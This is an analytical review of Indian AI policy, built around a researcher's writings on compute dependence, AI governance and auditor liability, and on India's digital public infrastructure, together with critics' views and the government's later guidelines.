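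The marketplace could benefit Reliance, ORF's largest donor, if Reliance uses it to offer capacity from its planned data centres. University access and thousands of small data centres would help Reliance less, and might even create competition for it. *Digital Dreams, Real Challenges* is more open to criticism on this point, because it cites a deal between Nvidia and Jio Platforms as a promising partnership without mentioning that Jio belongs to Reliance.

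The chapter is less reliable on technical details. Nandi writes that training a model like ChatGPT takes three times as long as using it, because the training data are about 3 million times larger than a prompt. The factor of three is roughly right for each piece of text the model processes. But to compare training with answering a single prompt, she should have multiplied the two numbers, which gives about nine million. The correction strengthens her point that training needs large clusters of chips while everyday use does not.

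She notes that most Indian demand comes from companies that use models in their products, so India should also provide compute for smaller and specialised models. The government later took a similar position in *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*, a chapter of the Economic Survey from early 2026. The chapter favours AI designed for particular sectors and describes pursuing scale for its own sake as neither efficient nor necessary.

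In their chapter on institutions, Nandi, Chandola and Chakravarty call for a central regulator and better coordination between India's separate missions for AI, supercomputing and semiconductors. They also want partnerships to help fill the gap in compute. Nandi suggests in her chapter that India negotiate time on American supercomputers under an existing technology agreement. This would be quick and cheap, but the access would be one more thing Washington could withdraw. She remained interested in cooperation with the United States, and *Shaping U.S.-India AI Cooperation* (Kuehn and Nandi, 2025) collects work from a fellowship programme between the two countries, although the views in it are the individual authors' own.

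### Does partnership reduce dependence or prolong it?

The India chapter of *AI Nationalism(s)*, published in March 2024 by the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, argues that a lack of computing power and large models holds back India's attempt to join global AI supply chains, and that the government's efforts are fragmented. Nandi and Yadav, whose *Digital Dreams, Real Challenges* came out later, would accept much of this diagnosis. But the institute also considers self-reliance across the whole supply chain hard to achieve, which is a problem for any plan that treats partnership as a step towards it.

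Nandan Nilekani, co-founder of the IT company Infosys, thinks India should build useful services in its own languages and leave the race for chips and large models to others. In August 2026 he argued that infrastructure eventually becomes a commodity and that the value will move to applications, according to IANS's *India poised to lead next phase of AI revolution* (2026). He was not responding to Nandi either, but if he is right, much of the dependence she worries about would be harmless.

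He may be right about prices, but a commodity is safe to import only if the buyer can turn to other sellers, and a few American companies lead in both chips and cloud services. Governments can also restrict exports. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped exports of advanced AI chips to most countries, including India. The Trump administration withdrew it in May, before companies had to comply, but India had no domestic chip that could have replaced the lost imports. Nandi and Yadav had already pointed out that India's subsidies for chip manufacturing did not cover advanced GPUs.

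Some foreign partnerships reduce India's dependence more than others. Nandi and Yadav list two agreements that MeitY signed with American companies, without distinguishing between them. IBM offered access to Watsonx, its platform for building AI models, while Meta agreed to make its open-source model available to Indian developers. IBM can end access to its platform or raise the price. Meta can stop releasing new models, but Indian developers can keep running and adapting the one they have downloaded. Contracts that leave India with datasets, models or trained engineers reduce dependence even if the partner later withdraws, and a roadmap of the kind Nandi and Yadav propose could require public bodies to prefer them. India has no such option for chips yet, and partnerships there mostly give it time to develop its own.

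## What does she make of India's AI rules and its digital public infrastructure?

In *AI Governance in India*, a September 2025 brief for the National Bureau of Asian Research, Nandi broadly supports applying India's existing laws to AI instead of passing one overarching law. Her main criticism is that the government had not planned for a profession that can check whether AI systems comply.

### Deliberate planning and quick reactions

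Nandi describes Indian AI policy as a mix of deliberate and reactive measures. The deliberate ones include the 2018 national strategy, the four expert committees that informed it, and a 2023 report by seven working groups on subjects such as datasets, skills and chips. The reactive ones followed public alarm. After deepfakes of female celebrities spread online in 2023, for instance, MeitY used its existing rules to make online platforms act against such content.

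Her account omits MeitY's short-lived permission requirement of March 2024, the clearest example of a reactive measure, and mentions only the version that replaced it. This omission makes it easier to conclude, as she does, that India has avoided a "rush to regulate".

### How the January 2025 draft would work

The draft guidelines that MeitY released in January 2025 combined technical tools with existing laws, which regulators would enforce using the powers they already have. Nandi's best examples come from finance. Since 2019 the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the stock market regulator, has made market intermediaries report the AI tools they offer or use. In 2024 it proposed holding them responsible for how they use AI, particularly when they base decisions on its output. Under that proposal, SEBI could hold a stockbroker responsible for bad advice that an AI tool gave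 clients, even without an AI law.

On the technical side, software would look for harms too numerous for officials to find by hand. One idea in the draft was to give creators and publishers of online content unique digital identities, so investigators could trace a deepfake to its source. The IndiaAI Mission was already supporting projects on bias mitigation, fairness testing and auditing tools.

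The draft covered AI systems from development to widespread use, and everyone involved from data providers to end users. It also proposed an interministerial committee, a technical secretariat and a database of AI incidents. If several lenders reported the same bias to the database, for example, officials might discover that they had all built on the same foundation model.

### Who would check the systems?

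Nandi thinks this plan overlooks what she calls the professionalisation of AI governance. Somebody has to work out how existing laws apply to AI, and technical tools need skilled people and standard methods before anyone will trust their results. She recommends that India develop audits, set standards for auditing and risk management, and define auditors' legal liability.

Her example is TEC 57050:2023, a standard from the engineering centre of India's telecoms department for assessing and rating the fairness of AI systems. She suggests combining it with international criteria such as ISO 42001. She doesn't explain what either standard covers, but they complement each other well because the Indian one is for testing a particular system for bias, while ISO 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI.

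Take the hypothetical lender whose credit-scoring tool approves 60% of men and 45% of women with the same incomes and repayment records. An audit under both standards could go as follows:

1. The auditor assesses the risk of bias by asking where the training data came from, which groups the tool might disadvantage and how serious a wrong refusal would be.
2. The auditor and the lender choose a measure of fairness and a threshold. They might require women's approval rate to be at least 80% of men's, a rule of thumb from American employment law.
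3. The auditor tests the tool. Women's approval rate is 75% of men's (45 divided by 60), so the tool fails. With men at 60%, it would need to approve at least 48% of women to pass.
4. For ISO 42001, the auditor checks whether the lender has named someone responsible for the tool, assessed its effects on applicants, and kept monitoring it after launch.

The second step matters most because a different measure could change the result. The lender might prefer to compare only the men and women who would have repaid their loans. But nobody knows whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, so the auditor would have to estimate this. The method also works better for a tool that makes yes-or-no decisions than for a chatbot, which can give millions of different answers.

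Nandi does not say to whom auditors should be liable, or for what. One model is India's Companies Act of 2013, under which financial auditors convicted of certain breaches must pay damages to shareholders and creditors for losses that their misleading statements caused. A similar rule for AI might let rejected applicants claim damages from an auditor who had certified the lender's tool without running the tests. This would give auditors a reason to be thorough even though the lender pays their fees.

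But accountants have established standards for competent work. Without such standards, an AI auditor could not know in advance what a court would consider negligent, and might refuse the work or charge more than a startup could afford. India would therefore need to settle the audit standards before imposing liability.

Mohanty recommends voluntary audits "where feasible", along with self-certification and transparency reports, because voluntary codes have no legal force. Nandi thinks that finding out where a system failed and who is responsible will require mandatory compliance mechanisms, adjusted to the size of the company. She also wants to avoid adding to the pressure on public spending. Private audits would move much of the cost to companies, but central and state governments would still need staff who could understand and act on the audit reports.

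### Building rules into technology

Nandi compares the draft's approach with India's DPI, which builds consent and authentication into its software. A bank's system can withhold a customer's records until the customer approves the request, so compliance does not depend only on the bank's good behaviour.

The comparison works best for rules that a computer can check. Software can verify that a customer has given consent, but people have to decide which measure of fairness a lender should meet. AI rules therefore need more human judgement than most DPI rules, which strengthens Nandi's case for trained auditors.

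She had written about DPI at more length two months earlier. "The DPI Principles Guiding India's Digital Ascent", her chapter with Manisha Rathi in the volume that Srinivasan and colleagues edited, grew out of a panel discussion in August 2024. One of the two panellists was Sharad Sharma, co-founder of iSPIRT, a volunteer group that helped develop India Stack, and the chapter is largely sympathetic to the people who built these systems. Rathi and Nandi set out five principles, or "sutras", for deciding what counts as DPI:

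- Citizens control how others collect, store and use their data.
- Systems work with one another through open interfaces, so that people can change providers.
- Law and technology work together to keep the system secure and accountable.
- Private companies cannot monopolise the services.
- Nobody can turn the system into a tool of surveillance, exclusion or coercion.

The first principle is easiest to see in the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA), India's framework for sharing data with consent. Suppose a woman applies for a loan and the lender wants her bank statements. The lender requests them through an account aggregator, a company that the RBI licenses to carry financial data, and specifies which statements it wants, for what purpose and for how long. If she approves the request on her phone, her bank encrypts the statements and sends them through the aggregator, which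 cannot read them. She can later withdraw her consent to further sharing.

This gives her more control than handing over a full set of paper statements. But she may have little real choice if every lender asks for the same data. The software also can't stop the lender from misusing the statements after decrypting them, so the third principle, combining technology with law, matters as much as the first.

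### Does DPI prevent monopolies?

Rathi and Nandi say that UPI increased competition by reducing reliance on card payments. Yet in the next chapter of the same volume, Pramoth Kumar Joseph and Tanusha Tyagi report that companies like PhonePe and Google Pay process over 93% of UPI transactions. The National Payments Corporation of India, which runs UPI, announced in 2020 that it would limit each app to 30% of transactions, but in December 2024 it postponed the limit again, until the end of 2026.

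UPI's interoperability does reduce the harm. A PhonePe user can pay someone on Google Pay, so users can switch apps and still pay the same people. A closed network would not allow this. UPI has therefore prevented a monopoly over the payment system, but it has not produced a competitive market in payment apps.

Their other example is weaker. In 2016 the telecoms company Jio used Aadhaar to sign up customers in ten minutes. Rathi and Nandi present this as weakening private monopoly because competitors had to follow, but Jio later became India's largest mobile operator. They don't mention in the chapter that Jio belongs to Reliance, ORF's largest donor. They also claim that Jio passed 100 million subscribers within a week, but it took more than five months.

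The chapter has other factual errors. It dates Aadhaar's launch to 2019 in the main text and 2009 in a footnote, but India issued the first Aadhaar numbers in September 2010. It also puts UPI at over 15 million transactions a month, but the actual figure in late 2024 was about a thousand times higher.

### How public is it?

The Indian NGO IT for Change takes a harsher view of DPI. Its *Recovering the 'Public' in India's Digital Public Infrastructure Strategy* (preliminary draft, January 2025) argues that the state builds the infrastructure while private companies take most of the gains, and that citizens give up their data in exchange for public services.

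Its main example of this "data fee" is health. During the pandemic, people who needed a vaccine had to use the government's CoWIN portal, which automatically created a digital health ID, according to a researcher whom IT for Change interviewed. Poor households also have to verify their identity through Aadhaar to register for the government's main health insurance scheme. In both cases, people who refuse to share their data have to give up a vaccine or insurance they badly need.

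The government signed more than ten agreements with private organisations, including Microsoft, Amazon and Jio, for Agri Stack, a set of linked databases on farmers, land and crops. IT for Change complains that officials did not properly consult farmers, and warns that lenders could use the data to target those in financial trouble. The criticism about consultation is stronger, because the draft contains no example of lenders doing this.

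IT for Change also disputes the benefits of Aadhaar. Rathi and Nandi write that linking gas subsidies to it saved INR 127 billion by removing duplicate and fraudulent connections. IT for Change says that nobody can independently verify the government's much larger claim of INR 2.25 trillion in savings across welfare schemes, and that people wrongly excluded by the system have no effective way to complain. It cites a large randomised experiment on subsidised food in the state of Jharkhand by Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar. They found that biometric checks alone did not reduce leakage, and that people who had not previously registered an ID received 10% less. The experiment is better evidence than a total of claimed savings, but it covers one programme in one state, so it doesn't show that Aadhaar failed elsewhere.

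Rathi and Nandi do not respond to IT for Change, but their chapter contains a partial answer. They want DPI rules to include ways to handle complaints, and they propose "conscience keepers" to make sure everyone follows the principles. These would be universities, think tanks or non-profits, independent of both the government and the systems' owners. Investigations by such bodies could have exposed a problem like the automatic health IDs. But Rathi and Nandi say little about how farmers or patients should share in the profits companies make from their data.

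The conscience keepers would also have no power to compel anyone. Rathi and Nandi prefer them partly because people can break laws and manipulate regulations. But one safeguard they praise, deleting Aadhaar authentication records after six months, owes much to the courts. The original rules let the authority keep records for years, until the Supreme Court set the six-month limit in 2018. Conscience keepers could also find it difficult to be independent. ORF would qualify for the role as a think tank, but it works closely with the government and takes money from Jio's parent company. Nandi's September brief makes a better proposal, because its auditors would at least face legal consequences for careless work.

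### What the government did next

MeitY published the final *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) on 5 November, two months after Nandi's brief. They contain seven principles and recommend an AI Governance Group, a committee of technology and policy experts, and an AI Safety Institute, according to the Press Information Bureau's official summary, *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026). One principle puts innovation ahead of restraint. In *India's New AI Governance Plan is Much Ado About Nothing*, Sinha (2025) objected that the framework relied largely on industry regulating itself. In December the government told Parliament that existing laws and sectoral regulators could regulate AI, and that India did not need one overarching AI law at that stage.

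India has made some binding AI rules under existing law. In February 2026 MeitY amended its rules for online platforms to require labels on AI-generated audio, images and video. Nandi supports using existing law in this way, which was much faster than drafting a new act.

By April the government had set up the coordinating body as the AI Governance and Economic Group. Aryan (2026) reported in *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* that officials expected the group to push for a unified legal framework covering every AI company operating in India, including foreign developers of language models. The framework would also create regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test products under supervision. A separate expert committee, with members from the Indian Institutes of Technology and industry, would advise the group.

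The minister in charge of MeitY, Ashwini Vaishnaw, then moved towards legislation. On 8 October he promised a consultation paper on safety and deepfakes within a month, but said that legislation alone could not govern AI and called for a "techno-legal solution", according to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). Two weeks later he said the risks had crossed a threshold that called for a law, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026). EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) noted that he gave no reason for the change. The paper had not appeared by 6 December, when MeitY attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

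Several of the things Nandi supported have happened. India has a coordinating group and an expert committee, although both ideas go back to the January 2025 draft and are not evidence of her influence. The government has also extended DPI to AI. On 31 October MeitY launched a handbook on using DEPA to share AI training data while protecting privacy (Hindustan Times, *Govt rolls out data-sharing framework to boost AI training while protecting privacy*, 2026). Her more distinctive proposal, making AI auditors legally liable, has made less progress. The final guidelines recommend reviewing the law for gaps on liability, which could include auditors, but there is no clear sign that the government plans to adopt her proposal.

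### Does India need a single AI law?

The best argument for a comprehensive law is that existing laws leave gaps. The RBI tells lenders not to discriminate by sex, caste or religion, so it has a basis for acting against the biased lending tool. But India has no general law against discrimination by private employers. If recruitment software rejected applicants because of their religion, there might be no rule or regulator to stop it. A single law could give people the same right to complain in every sector and place duties directly on foundation model developers, whom sectoral regulators rarely reach.

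Nandi's brief contains several reasons for caution about such a law, though she doesn't argue against it directly. AI keeps changing, so detailed rules may soon be out of date. Small companies cannot handle the same compliance work as large ones, and India has other urgent demands on public money. She also wants India to keep to the "pro-innovation" approach that the G20 countries endorsed in 2023.

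These reasons support a short law, with duties that vary by risk and company size, better than they support having no law, and some of her own proposals probably require one. MeitY cannot make auditors liable to the public through voluntary guidelines, and the central regulator that she, Chandola and Chakravarty called for in January 2025 would need legal powers to be effective. A short act could establish the regulator, require audits for high-risk uses such as lending and hiring, and define auditors' liability, while leaving technical standards to bodies that can revise them more quickly. This would fit her proposals better than relying on existing laws alone.
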